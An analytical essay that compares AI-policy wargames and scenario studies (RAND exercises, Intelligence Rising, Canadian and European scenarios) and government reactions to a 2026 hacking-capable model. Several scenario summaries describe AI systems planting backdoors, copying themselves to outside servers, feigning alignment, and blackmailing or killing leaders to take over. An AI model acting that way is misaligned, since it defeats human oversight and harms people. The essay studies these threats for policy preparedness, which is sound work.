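RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, amid reports of similar attacks around the world. The government cannot establish who is responsible. The players have to consider military options against the suspected states and a possible shutdown of digital systems.

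All four groups discussed who the attacker might be, and their advice depended heavily on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
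| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation in clearing infected networks. If officials thought there was a 60% chance that China was responsible and a 40% chance that an AI was, acting on the likelier explanation would carry a 40% chance of wrongly confronting the country whose help they most needed. Waiting would also be risky, because an AI would keep spreading and a hostile state might attack again.

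Some players suggested measures that would be useful whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and making plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give the government some time to find the culprit without committing the country to a war or a partnership.

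The players had good reason to wait, because they did not know who was attacking them, but fear of further attacks made it harder to be patient. Every group wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and players said that uncertainty about this would push them toward aggressive and preventive action.

In the second turn, set a week later, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate with the players, and no one knows what they want. Every group now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. The players wished that Washington and Beijing had already set up a back channel to discuss rogue AI, so that officials would be familiar with the problem and with each other.

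This came closer than anything else in RAND's published exercises to persuading a whole group of players to work with China. However, the scenario makes that choice easier by giving the players a confirmed answer. Real investigators might disagree for months, and China would also have to accept their finding. In Steven's scenario, for example, Beijing suspects that the American verdict on Agent-4 is a political manoeuvre. If the players had already recommended a military response in the first turn, a real Chinese government would have had even less reason to believe them in the second.

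The players still saw China as a threat. They asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the United States while it dealt with the attack. The same officials might therefore have to reassure Beijing that they wanted its help and also warn it not to exploit the attack. A back channel would be useful for this too, since public threats and private requests for help can easily undermine each other.

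Many players doubted that an effective response was still possible once the agents had spread so far. Every group wanted to counterattack, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications. The government would then need a separate, secure way to talk to companies and allies before it could coordinate anything.

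Even a targeted shutdown of infected machines was difficult. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how the government could turn them off. Many of the robots could be foreign-made, so the government would have to work with companies abroad. Some players proposed building a physical off switch into each machine, because agents that had taken over its software could ignore a remote command. Two groups worried that such switches might create security and civil rights problems.

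Players in two groups also argued about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, as in a civil defence campaign. Others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group reached agreement, but both wanted a plan for communicating with the public.

### Containing AI without pausing it

None of this amounted to a slowdown in AI development, and Smith and colleagues do not record any group proposing to halt AI research. At least some players in every run argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying defensive systems quickly during the crisis. Officials can thus see even a confirmed loss of control as a reason to continue developing AI.

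Their argument has some merit, because the players in the AI Futures Project's Washington session unplugged every server and then had no AI to help them against the one that was hiding. But a defensive system built in a hurry could have the same faults as the agents it was meant to fight. OpenBrain makes this mistake in AI 2027 when it puts Agent-4 in charge of its network security.

The design of the exercise may partly explain why nobody seems to have called for a halt. RAND asks which capabilities and plans the government lacks, which invites suggestions for things to build. The players also did not know who had made the agents, so they had no particular company to restrain, and they wanted a way to trace an agent to its origin or owner. If the briefing had named an American laboratory whose model had escaped, ordering it to stop its research would have been a much more obvious option.

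*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus that someone designed with AI causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security.

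The players disagreed about whether AI made biological threats somewhat worse or changed them fundamentally. The first view gives little reason to hold back a useful technology, since the same groups would be dangerous without it. The players gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help whichever view was right. As in Robot Insurgency, people who disagreed about AI found it easier to agree on a defence against its effects.

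In most of the economic games, players also warned that the government might not cope. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and the main concern was that this would overwhelm existing safety nets. In AI 2027, Steven's scenario and Plan A, job losses are an important source of public pressure for a slowdown. An official who sees job losses mainly as a problem for unemployment insurance may respond with money without changing the pace of AI research, as the White House does in August in AI 2027.

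### Cyber Surprise and the other triggers

RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise begins with China suddenly taking the lead in AI hacking. RAND ran it six times and published the results in March 2026. The players tended to favour aggressive responses.

The players' reaction complicates a suggestion by one of Plan A's authors that the United States would become keener on a deal if it were behind. In Cyber Surprise the American side is behind, at least in hacking, yet the players leaned toward confrontation. A country that fears its rival will soon use a new weapon may not want to spend the remaining time negotiating. But hacking is a narrower field than AI as a whole, and officials might think they could catch up in it by acting boldly. They might feel differently about a Chinese superintelligence that they had no hope of matching.

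A gap in hacking ability can also be hard to measure. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's best model has a 2.4-fold advantage over DeepCent's in April, yet American cyberattacks achieve almost nothing. If China had a lead of that size, an aggressive American response might do more damage than the lead itself. The players would need to know how large the gap was and what China could do with it, but a real intelligence agency might be able to tell them only that there was a gap.

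The Chinese programme in Two Moonshots is in some respects a milder trigger than the gap in Cyber Surprise, which already exists when the players hear of it. The programme has not yet produced anything, it may fail, and its timetable gives Washington up to a year to respond. That leaves room to approach Beijing, as some players wanted to do. Both scenarios direct attention to China, but Cyber Surprise, which allows less time, seems to have produced more support for confrontation. This comparison is only suggestive, since the scenarios differ in much more than timing.

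On its own, a company's claim to have reached AGI could alarm officials about the technology, make them eager to exploit it, or leave them wondering whether it was true. In Two Moonshots, the claim comes with a Chinese threat and a request for help, both of which favour acceleration. Of these triggers, only the claim concerns something under American jurisdiction. Washington can require an American company to answer questions, but it cannot inspect a Chinese data centre or question a rogue agent.

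The attack in Robot Insurgency is the most violent of the four events, but its 26 deaths could lead to either confrontation or cooperation with China, depending on whom officials blame. Because the groups considered different culprits for the same attack, the exercise provides better evidence about the effect of blame than a comparison between scenarios could. If a misaligned AI caused the first serious incident and officials blamed China, even for a week, they might commit to a race before they learned the truth.

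### What RAND counts

RAND's reports mostly summarise discussions. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues often state how many groups discussed a subject. For instance, all four discussed who was responsible, two discussed the public's reaction, and one raised the problem of compromised communications. But they do not state how many groups recommended force in the first turn, what each group finally advised the President to do, or how many players disagreed. In their summary of Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues describe the players who favoured acceleration and those who favoured an entente without giving the size of either group, so the entente may have had the support of half the players or of only one in each session.

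The findings also depend on RAND's interpretation. Notetakers recorded needs that players stated and needs that the discussion only implied, and RAND analysts then decided which issues had mattered most. The team also made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its courses of action between runs, so the four groups did not play exactly the same exercise.

The mix of players varied even more. Of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, RAND lists 17 as current or former government principals or staff and 33 as analysts. All 11 players in the fourth run belonged to the government group, compared with six of the 39 in the other three runs. They came from a wide range of agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. Smith and colleagues combine the results of all four runs, so readers can't compare the fourth group's advice with that of the third, in which nine of the 12 players were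 junior analysts.

Once RAND has run a scenario often enough, it intends to look for trends. It is also considering new versions of Robot Insurgency, including one in which players can quickly analyse the attack and find out who is behind it. If notetakers recorded each group's final recommendation in both this version and the original, RAND could measure how often better attribution kept officials from blaming the wrong country.

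## Intelligence Rising and scenario studies made for Canada and Europe

In RAND's exercises, the Chinese programme and the American company are only described in a briefing, so neither can bargain, lie or steal. The game Intelligence Rising has people play those roles and covers several years, long enough for treaties to fail and governments to change. Its players still represent the powers that lead in AI. Studies made for Canada and Europe cover governments in a weaker position, which have to deal with what the United States, China and a few companies decide.

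### Several years in an afternoon

A group of academics has been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019. In *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes it as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers. Players act as elected officials and their AI advisers, or as chief executives and their management teams. Usually two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play AI companies. A full game uses cards and dice and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

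The teams advance along a technology tree, a chart on which each discovery unlocks later ones. The most advanced technologies are forms of what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change economies and the balance of power. Teams can negotiate with one another and take secret actions. Each turn represents two years.

On this timescale, everything in AI 2027 from the theft of Agent-2 to superintelligence would fit into half a turn, and a two-month lead would hardly matter. The game therefore can't show much about a vote held within weeks of a leaked memo, but it is better suited to slower processes, such as how a treaty weakens over time or what happens when a new administration takes office. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables. RAND's exercises assume politics stays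 much as it is today, so they can't test its effect.

### What the facilitators saw

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) look for recurring patterns in the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years, or almost 200 hours of play. Facilitators probably remember a spectacular betrayal better than an uneventful turn, and some of them helped design the game. Conditions also varied, since some games took place online, where Gruetzemacher says people tended to lose interest or work on their emails. Even so, a pattern that recurs over dozens of games is better evidence than one player's account of a single game.

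Espionage and theft were among the recurring patterns in Intelligence Rising games. AI 2027 includes China's theft of Agent-2 as part of its written story, whereas the players in these games came up with the idea of stealing on their own. The rules encourage theft because stealing a technology saves a team research time and secret actions make it easy to try, though real spies have similar incentives.

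The companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. The players had no shares to protect and no investors to please, which suggests that competition alone can produce this behaviour, though they may have been imitating how they expect technology executives to behave. Either way, the government teams had to rely on the companies' word, as the President does in AI 2027.

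No team delayed deploying a system over safety concerns. This finding depends less on the facilitators' memories than the other findings do, because they would probably have remembered an exception. It also fits the companies' behaviour, since a team that has spent most of the game reaching a technology gives up an immediate advantage by not using it.

States and companies made agreements, but teams also broke them. The length of a turn may contribute to this. If a team cheats secretly at the start of a two-year turn, the others may find out only when it reveals a new capability, too late to punish it.

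Teams playing governments mostly made policy in reaction to events. Some that thought they were falling behind resorted to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the designers have become more worried about this over the years. The prospect of a rival with a decisive technology was enough to prompt such action, even without a rogue AI.

### When the players cooperated

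The games went best when players recognised early how much was at stake, coordinated with their rivals and paused before anyone reached AGI. This is compatible with the finding that nobody delayed deployment for safety, because agreeing not to build a system is different from refusing to use one that already exists. The early pauses also fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

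These observations can't establish that an early pause caused the good outcomes, because players who trusted each other may have been more likely both to pause and to avoid a war. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since a facilitator who considers AGI dangerous will naturally judge that a game with a pause went well.

Unexpected crises could change a game dramatically, and since policy was mostly reactive, crises often prompted governments to act. Gruetzemacher says that safety can still be a priority without a crisis if officials treat it as part of national security, and he points to Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This framing may work for theft or biological weapons, but it could also draw in officials who see AI mainly as a contest with China, as happens in AI 2027 after OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2's hacking.

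Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that actors without a frontier laboratory had few actions available and little effect on the game. This is partly due to the game's design, since a technology tree favours actors who can advance along it. But most governments have no frontier laboratory, and two of the studies written for them start from that fact.

### Five futures for Canada

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. Their hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The participants included intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They read a background paper beforehand and discussed a set of possible futures in groups, rather than playing a turn-based game.

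Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the five scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) from 30 combinations of three factors: the speed of AI progress (five options), whether people could control the resulting systems, and whether there would be many leading developers, two or one. They favoured extreme combinations because governments tend to neglect them. All five scenarios are set in 2030.

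| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and in wide use | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Economic upheaval, and people gradually losing their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
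| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | A very fast and destructive war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

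Automated AI research separates the Precarious Precipice from the last three scenarios. On the precipice, AI already makes researchers much faster, but the problems they face are getting harder. In the other three, the feedback loop between better AI and faster research outpaces that difficulty, and superintelligence soon follows AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out a scenario with AGI alone because they expect that stage to be very short. They think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included two scenarios where people can because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

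Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, provided facilitators for two of the groups in Ottawa. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) later set out four scenarios of its own, also meant as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions.

### What officials in Ottawa would know

The Precarious Precipice is the scenario that comes closest to a decision point, and the officials in it know the least about the state of AI progress. Experts disagree about whether progress is slowing down or speeding up, and a breakthrough could start an intelligence explosion at any time. The group that discussed this scenario described AGI as always one innovation away. A government that waited for the experts to agree would probably not know which of them were right until the breakthrough happened.

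Canada might not notice even a breakthrough. In the group discussing a superintelligence under American control, some people thought a company might start weakening its competitors before announcing the system, or even before finishing it. The group discussing China considered a programme that stayed secret. Other countries would then notice only that China was pulling ahead in health, education, technology and trade, perhaps too late to respond.

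Officials could also act on false beliefs. Participants pointed out that a widespread belief that a rival had superintelligence could lead to war, whether or not the system existed. They also imagined that a country might pretend to destroy its superintelligence under an agreement but keep developing it in secret, leaving others to believe it was gone.

From outside, a superintelligence under human control could look much like one that had escaped it. In the rogue scenario, the system first pretends to share human goals, helping with useful technologies and giving its hosts good strategic advice while it builds up the means to do without them. Ottawa would want to help shut down a rogue system, but to negotiate with whoever controlled one that was still under human control. Only inspectors with access to the system could hope to tell which it was, and Canada would have no right to send inspectors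 unless it had negotiated that right beforehand.

In the closing discussion, several participants therefore asked for as much warning as possible. They wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, and objective measures with thresholds that would trigger responses agreed in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend agreed thresholds, but a Canadian threshold would depend on measurements that foreign companies might refuse to supply.

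Participants' fear of a superintelligence depended on who owned it. Some people in the group discussing China called Chinese control the worst possible outcome, and nobody there named a benefit. They were less afraid of an American superintelligence because they regarded the United States as an ally with similar values. When asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested hoping to be on its good side. The group that had examined American control in detail was more worried, and named as the main risk a nuclear attack by a frightened rival, which Canada would face even if the superintelligence's owner were friendly.

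### Acting before the answer is clear

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The no-regrets measures include better cyberdefences, support for displaced workers, protection for whistleblowers and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The bets include limits on how much decision-making a society automates, a monitoring system that warns of imminent breakthroughs, and the ability to stop anyone in the world from creating a superintelligence until there is evidence that people can control it.

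A cautious government would normally carry out the first group and keep plans for the second in reserve. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want work on both to begin immediately, because a monitoring system or a treaty might not be ready in time if governments waited until they needed it. They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They include measures that may not be politically possible today, because a crisis can quickly change what is possible, as the Covid-19 pandemic did.

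The argument is convincing for plans and institutions that can sit unused until they are needed. It is harder to apply to the whole list because some of the bets conflict, and a government would have to choose between them. For the stall scenario, the list includes removing regulatory obstacles so that businesses adopt AI quickly. In the precipice scenario, governments may need to limit adoption, which would be harder once their economies depended on AI.

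A similar conflict exists over how many developers the world should have. One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands, and several people thought that spreading control might reduce the danger. But in the rogue scenario, the careful companies lose to ones that cut corners. Spreading control makes tyranny less likely but gives more developers the chance to make a fatal mistake. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest instead putting the most powerful AI under an international body that includes rival military powers, each of which could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize the system. They think no constitution could offer the same protection if the faction that controlled the AI also controlled the army.

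Canada can't place the largest bet alone, because it has no way to stop an American or Chinese laboratory. If the leading powers won't cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to begin work on agreements that those powers could join later. A group of smaller countries could work out definitions, inspection methods and emergency procedures without waiting for the United States. This would save time if a crisis changed American minds, but it would be of little use if the leading powers insisted on starting again on their own terms.

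Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose responding to a rogue superintelligence by isolating or destroying the data centre where it runs and, if it has already escaped, shutting down the internet and every computer it might have infected. Canada would need other countries to do the same at the same time. It would need less outside help to prepare its hospitals, banks and government offices to work through a long shutdown, and those preparations would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack.

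### What separates the European endings

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five stories with two endings each. In three of the stories, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, AI takes over much of the research into better AI. Arms Race resembles AI 2027 in several details, including Chinese spies who wait for a better model before they steal one. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the outside advisers, so these similarities are not independent evidence that events would go this way.

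Diplomacy centers on an AI agent called Nova, made by a fictional American company, FrontierAI. Nova secretly leaves backdoors in the company's systems while helping engineers improve security. After its public release in 2027, a user presses it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers, and the copies make about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before FrontierAI and the American military's Cyber Command shut them down. The damage is small, but it changes policy, which earlier research papers showing that a model had nearly escaped had failed to do. Policymakers had found those papers hard to follow.

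The President asks companies to pause deployments, and governments pool money for alignment research. Work on more capable models soon resumes. In February 2029 the most cautious American company, EthosAI, asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of capability, including those that companies use only internally. Some of the President's advisers now fear AI most, while others still fear China most. The two governments agree to restrict public releases of more capable models but let development continue privately.

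Both endings follow from that agreement. In one, researchers discover how to detect deception inside a model, and six months later they have a reliable way to prevent scheming. By late 2031 the United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries have signed a treaty that lets licensed companies develop AI up to a common ceiling. In the other ending, companies adopt designs that no longer reason in readable language, and alignment research falls behind. FrontierAI's chief executive then persuades a new President to allow a year-long trial of AI research agents. China copies the decision within days, and competition starts to replace the agreement.

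The endings of Diplomacy therefore depend mainly on what researchers discover and how companies train their models, but a government's choice about who can access the newest models may also contribute. In the bad ending, the ban on releases also keeps these models from foreign safety researchers, who can test their ideas only on weaker ones. Experts ask for the weights to be shared with a few trusted outsiders, but the American government hesitates because the models could reveal military secrets. In the good ending, European academics and safety institutes help to solve the problem. A government that wanted the better outcome could let more people work on the problem, though this would not guarantee a breakthrough.

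In Arms Race, China makes the choice that separates the two endings. The United States has secretly joined its three leading laboratories in a military project, and China has stolen their models but is falling behind again. In July 2028 the Chinese President offers a pause in military AI, tied to his demands over Taiwan. The United States refuses because it can't verify compliance. In one ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Largely automated command systems retaliate within seconds, and the war spreads to data centres in both countries. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens nuclear action unless the secret American project stops, and the United States agrees to pause some of its military programmes.

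The Americans accept in August what they rejected in July because refusing has become more dangerous, even though nobody has found a better way to verify a pause. This suggests that the lack of verification was never an absolute obstacle in the story. A blockade also leaves a few days for talks, whereas the invasion sets off machines that act too quickly for talks. The same President might have answered the blockade with force, so it would be reckless to conclude that nuclear threats are a good way to obtain a slowdown.

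Take-off gives governments the least choice at the point where its story splits into two endings. FrontierAI and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, have almost fully automated their research by the summer of 2028. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations, and the humans in charge mostly approve what the systems recommend. In one ending, the AIs broadly support human welfare, and by 2032 people are deciding together what kind of future they want. In the other, the AIs have only been pretending to support human welfare. They kill or blackmail leaders around the world and build a successor that takes over.

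The two endings differ in whether the AIs were aligned, which nobody could tell in 2030. The real decision point came in late 2027, when a few FrontierAI researchers suspected that the models were too well behaved and EthosAI urged the government to slow capabilities development. FrontierAI sidelined its doubters, and the government ignored EthosAI. Both endings follow these decisions, so the scenario can't show what a slowdown would have achieved.

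### Governments without a leading laboratory

In all three stories, Europe is late to learn about AI developments. In Diplomacy, FrontierAI's chief executive shows the President a new model in private. Other leaders first hear of it at a G7 summit, when the President hints that an American company has something smarter than most humans. In Arms Race, European intelligence has to uncover the American project. Similarly, allies in AI 2027 learn only through a leak that they have been seeing obsolete models. In Take-off, American and Chinese policymakers are better informed than Europeans because they have close ties with AI companies.

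Public releases are a poor substitute for this access. When FrontierAI publishes an open model in Take-off and declares that it has reached AGI, the model is already five months out of date. By then AI agents have tripled the pace of the company's research, so those five months contain about as much progress as 15 months did before. A European official could test the public model carefully, describe it accurately, and still badly misjudge what the company had.

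European governments also have less leverage than their place in the supply chain suggests. Advanced chip factories depend on Dutch lithography equipment. But in Arms Race, the United States uses its own export rules to stop European companies from selling chipmaking equipment and spare parts to China, without warning the European Union. The Commission's president responds by publicly hinting at the secret American project. European leaders soften their statements after the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products. In this scenario, Europe's dependence on those products matters more than America's dependence on European machines. By contrast, officials in the exercises by Shamir and colleagues could put pressure on a developer their government had funded.

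A government without a leading laboratory can choose whom to rely on, but not whether the most important research continues or pauses. In Take-off, Europe moves closer to China and favours Chinese open models, and UnboundAI consults European policymakers before releasing its superintelligent Sage models. These ties give them some of the access that Washington had denied them. Terrorists later use a version of Sage without safeguards to design a virus, and several travellers die before a lockdown contains it. The consultation didn't give Europe enough control to make the release safe.

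Another option is to contribute something the leading powers need. In Diplomacy, the European Commission offers 35% of the computing power in its new public data centres for safety and security research, and Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates international work. Britain and Canada organise a summit on AI security in 2026, before Nova escapes. The summit creates a working group on verifying treaties, the kind of early preparation that Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend. The group's work is still unfinished when the American and Chinese leaders need it in 2029.

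Neutral governments can also act as inspectors. After the blockade in Arms Race, the European Union and several neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories because neither superpower trusts the other to check. The European Union then argues that it can't monitor systems it doesn't understand, and gets permission to develop advanced AI itself, under American and Chinese supervision. This is the most influence Europe gains in any of the three stories, but it comes only after a nuclear standoff and creates a third power whose compliance the others have to verify.

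Canada might conclude that it would do better to concentrate on using AI well. Its national AI strategy of June 2026 covered economic benefits at length but did not address security. In the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a forum of Canadian experts on that strategy, Balkan Devlen responds to the objection that Canada need not plan for AGI because it will not build it. He thinks not building AGI is exactly why Canada should try to shape the rules while it still can. He wants the government to assign a mandate and budget to the gravest risks, including loss of control and a war between great powers.

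Devlen is right that Canada would share the consequences of a catastrophe it did nothing to cause, but he doesn't explain why the leading powers would listen to it. More computing power at home may not be enough to persuade them. Da Mota, writing in the same forum, argues that Canada would still depend on models owned by a few foreign companies. The European offer in Diplomacy suggests that computing power gives a government influence mainly when the government uses it for work that others want done.

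The game theory of Abraham and colleagues helps explain why smaller countries might consistently support restraint. A country that can't win the race gains nothing by speeding it up, but it still suffers if AGI built in haste causes a disaster. It should therefore prefer both leaders to go slowly, even if the shared loss would be too small to deter the leaders from racing. This also makes its advice easy to dismiss, because the leaders know it would recommend caution in any case.

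The Ottawa discussion complicates this, because Canada would care who won. Some participants feared a Chinese superintelligence far more than an American one, and a Canadian government that agreed with them might want Washington to keep racing. Canada would then be supporting a race without being able to inspect the leading models or decide when they were too dangerous to use.

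## How far fiction and games can predict a real government

RAND and Policy Horizons Canada say that their invented crises are not predictions, and the AI Futures Project says the same of Plan A. Designers of military games have long argued about how much they can learn about real decisions from an invented crisis. Readers can also compare the fiction with several decisions the US government made about powerful AI models in 2026.

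### What a game can show

Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, writes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that a war game "can never be truly predictive". He calls the results indicative. A game can reveal possibilities, and causes that might also operate in real life. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, for example, players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. Officials can learn from this that they would need to identify the culprit quickly, but not how likely a real National Security Council would be to blame China.

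Some findings are more reliable because they concern the real world. In one homeland security exercise that Rubel describes, a state agency learned that it would get federal help in a disaster only if it formally asked. RAND's players realised that they did not know how the government could switch off infected machines. If their departments don't know either, that is worth fixing even if no AI ever escapes.

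Scenario planners also make modest claims. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to the oil company Shell, which planned with scenarios and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. Such scenarios need to be plausible but not necessarily likely, since a company can prepare for a shortage without knowing the odds of one. But a president choosing between a race and a deal needs some odds that scenarios do not provide, above all the chance that the rival would keep the deal.

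Rubel would probably not count RAND's sessions as war games. The definition he uses requires players to represent opposing sides and make decisions that affect what happens next, but RAND's players are all American and the second turn is fixed. He also gives less weight to events whose only data are what people said around a table. By that standard, RAND's sessions are weak evidence of what a government would do.

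### How the design shapes the choice

In a written scenario, the author makes the president's decision. AI 2027 has the same committee vote both for and against a slowdown on the same evidence, so neither vote shows how often real officials would choose one.

Adding detail to a story can make it feel more likely while lowering the chance that it comes true as written. Suppose a story needs ten events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, but a reader who finds every step reasonable may feel much more confident. Psychologists call a closely related mistake the conjunction fallacy. The 11% applies only to that exact sequence, and a government could reach the same decision through many other sequences of events.

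Defenders of detailed scenarios can point to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which Astral Codex Ten judged to read like a "basically reasonable history" of the following years. The scenario included a government decision, the American controls on chip exports. This is a good reason to take his later work seriously, but it is one success, and people remember successful forecasts better than the many that failed.

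The date of a scenario also matters. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, with politics much as they were when the players met. In April 2026, a single model changed how several senior officials thought about AI. If RAND had set the game a few months later, it would have had to guess at that change. Plan A is set in 2028 or 2029, so it can start with a newly elected president.

Players differ from the officials they represent. Rubel finds that they tend to be more aggressive than they would be in real life, because no lives are at stake, no commanders object to dangerous orders, and players face no consequences after the game ends. This may partly explain the aggressive advice in RAND's Cyber Surprise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. RAND recruited real officials,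 but Smith and colleagues write that it chose some for their previous work on AI or interest in it, while a real cabinet would include people with neither.

The people running a game can also push it toward a result. In a Naval War College game in 2000, a few experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them for fast, aggressive decisions. The American side won decisively, and the organisers concluded that fast command was very valuable. Rubel thinks that conclusion was invalid because the leadership was unrealistic. A sponsor may also have an interest in the result. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024), a political blog, discusses a game from which Representative Mike Gallagher concluded that America should "arm Taiwan to the teeth". His committee was considering military aid for Taiwan at the time.

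Few designers run the same game often enough to separate a pattern from luck. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a small fleet crushed a larger one after a run of dice rolls with odds of about three in 10,000. Most war games take place only once, so nobody would know that such a result was a fluke. Four runs help only a little. If half of all possible groups would recommend talks with China, all four groups would still do so one time in 16. Combining results from different games is also risky, because organisers often invite the same experts, who make the same points each time.

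### The case for games

An article in War on the Rocks, a site about defence policy, argues that faulting wargames for lacking data is like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. The comparison is fair if a game's users want to understand how a crisis might unfold, but historians, unlike wargamers, study events that happened.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider make a stronger case for games, which Tecott (2022) examines in *Article Review 157*. They argue that players are more deeply involved than survey respondents, have to deal with one another and face the consequences of their choices. They also argue that experienced officials resemble real decision-makers more than ordinary survey respondents do. They advise designers to aim for realism, not prediction.

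Tecott thinks they may be claiming too little for their method. If a game can reveal why people act as they do, many runs that differ in only one respect should improve estimates of how others would act. Lawfare also recommends controlled experiments to counter designers' influence. Tecott still considers it a leap to assume that players would behave like leaders who could lose cities and millions of lives. She also advises researchers not to rely on games where real evidence is readily available, as it now is for some questions about AI.

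### April 2026: officials learn about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. As in AI 2027, the developer told the government about the model. In the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, a company official said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release. The briefings included staff from CISA and the renamed AI Safety Institute, two of the five bodies whose officials know about Agent-2 in AI 2027.

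Senior officials were already asking about AI and hacking. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had questioned the heads of leading AI companies a week earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting to make sure the banks were protecting their systems.

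Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, told The Hill (2026) that officials were realising AI had not reached the plateau some of them had predicted the previous summer. MacAskill and Moorhouse had feared that no single release would persuade everyone. Mythos did not, but it shows that one model can get the attention of a large part of a government within days.

AI 2027 correctly anticipated that hacking would alarm officials most and that they would want the model for themselves. The Treasury sought access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. By May, some officials favoured a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

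In the scenario, the White House works mainly with defence and intelligence officials, whereas the Treasury led much of the real response. The Pentagon was feuding with Anthropic over limits on military uses of its models and had declared the company a supply-chain risk. So the government can be at odds with a leading company even when officials badly want its technology. Mythos also became public almost at once, so Congress, allies and rival companies knew it existed, whereas the scenario's Agent-2 stays secret for months.

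The reports about Mythos concern hacking, not automated AI research. They show how officials react to a dangerous ability, but these officials had not yet faced the choice that the scenarios depict.

### A cancelled ceremony and an 18-day shutdown

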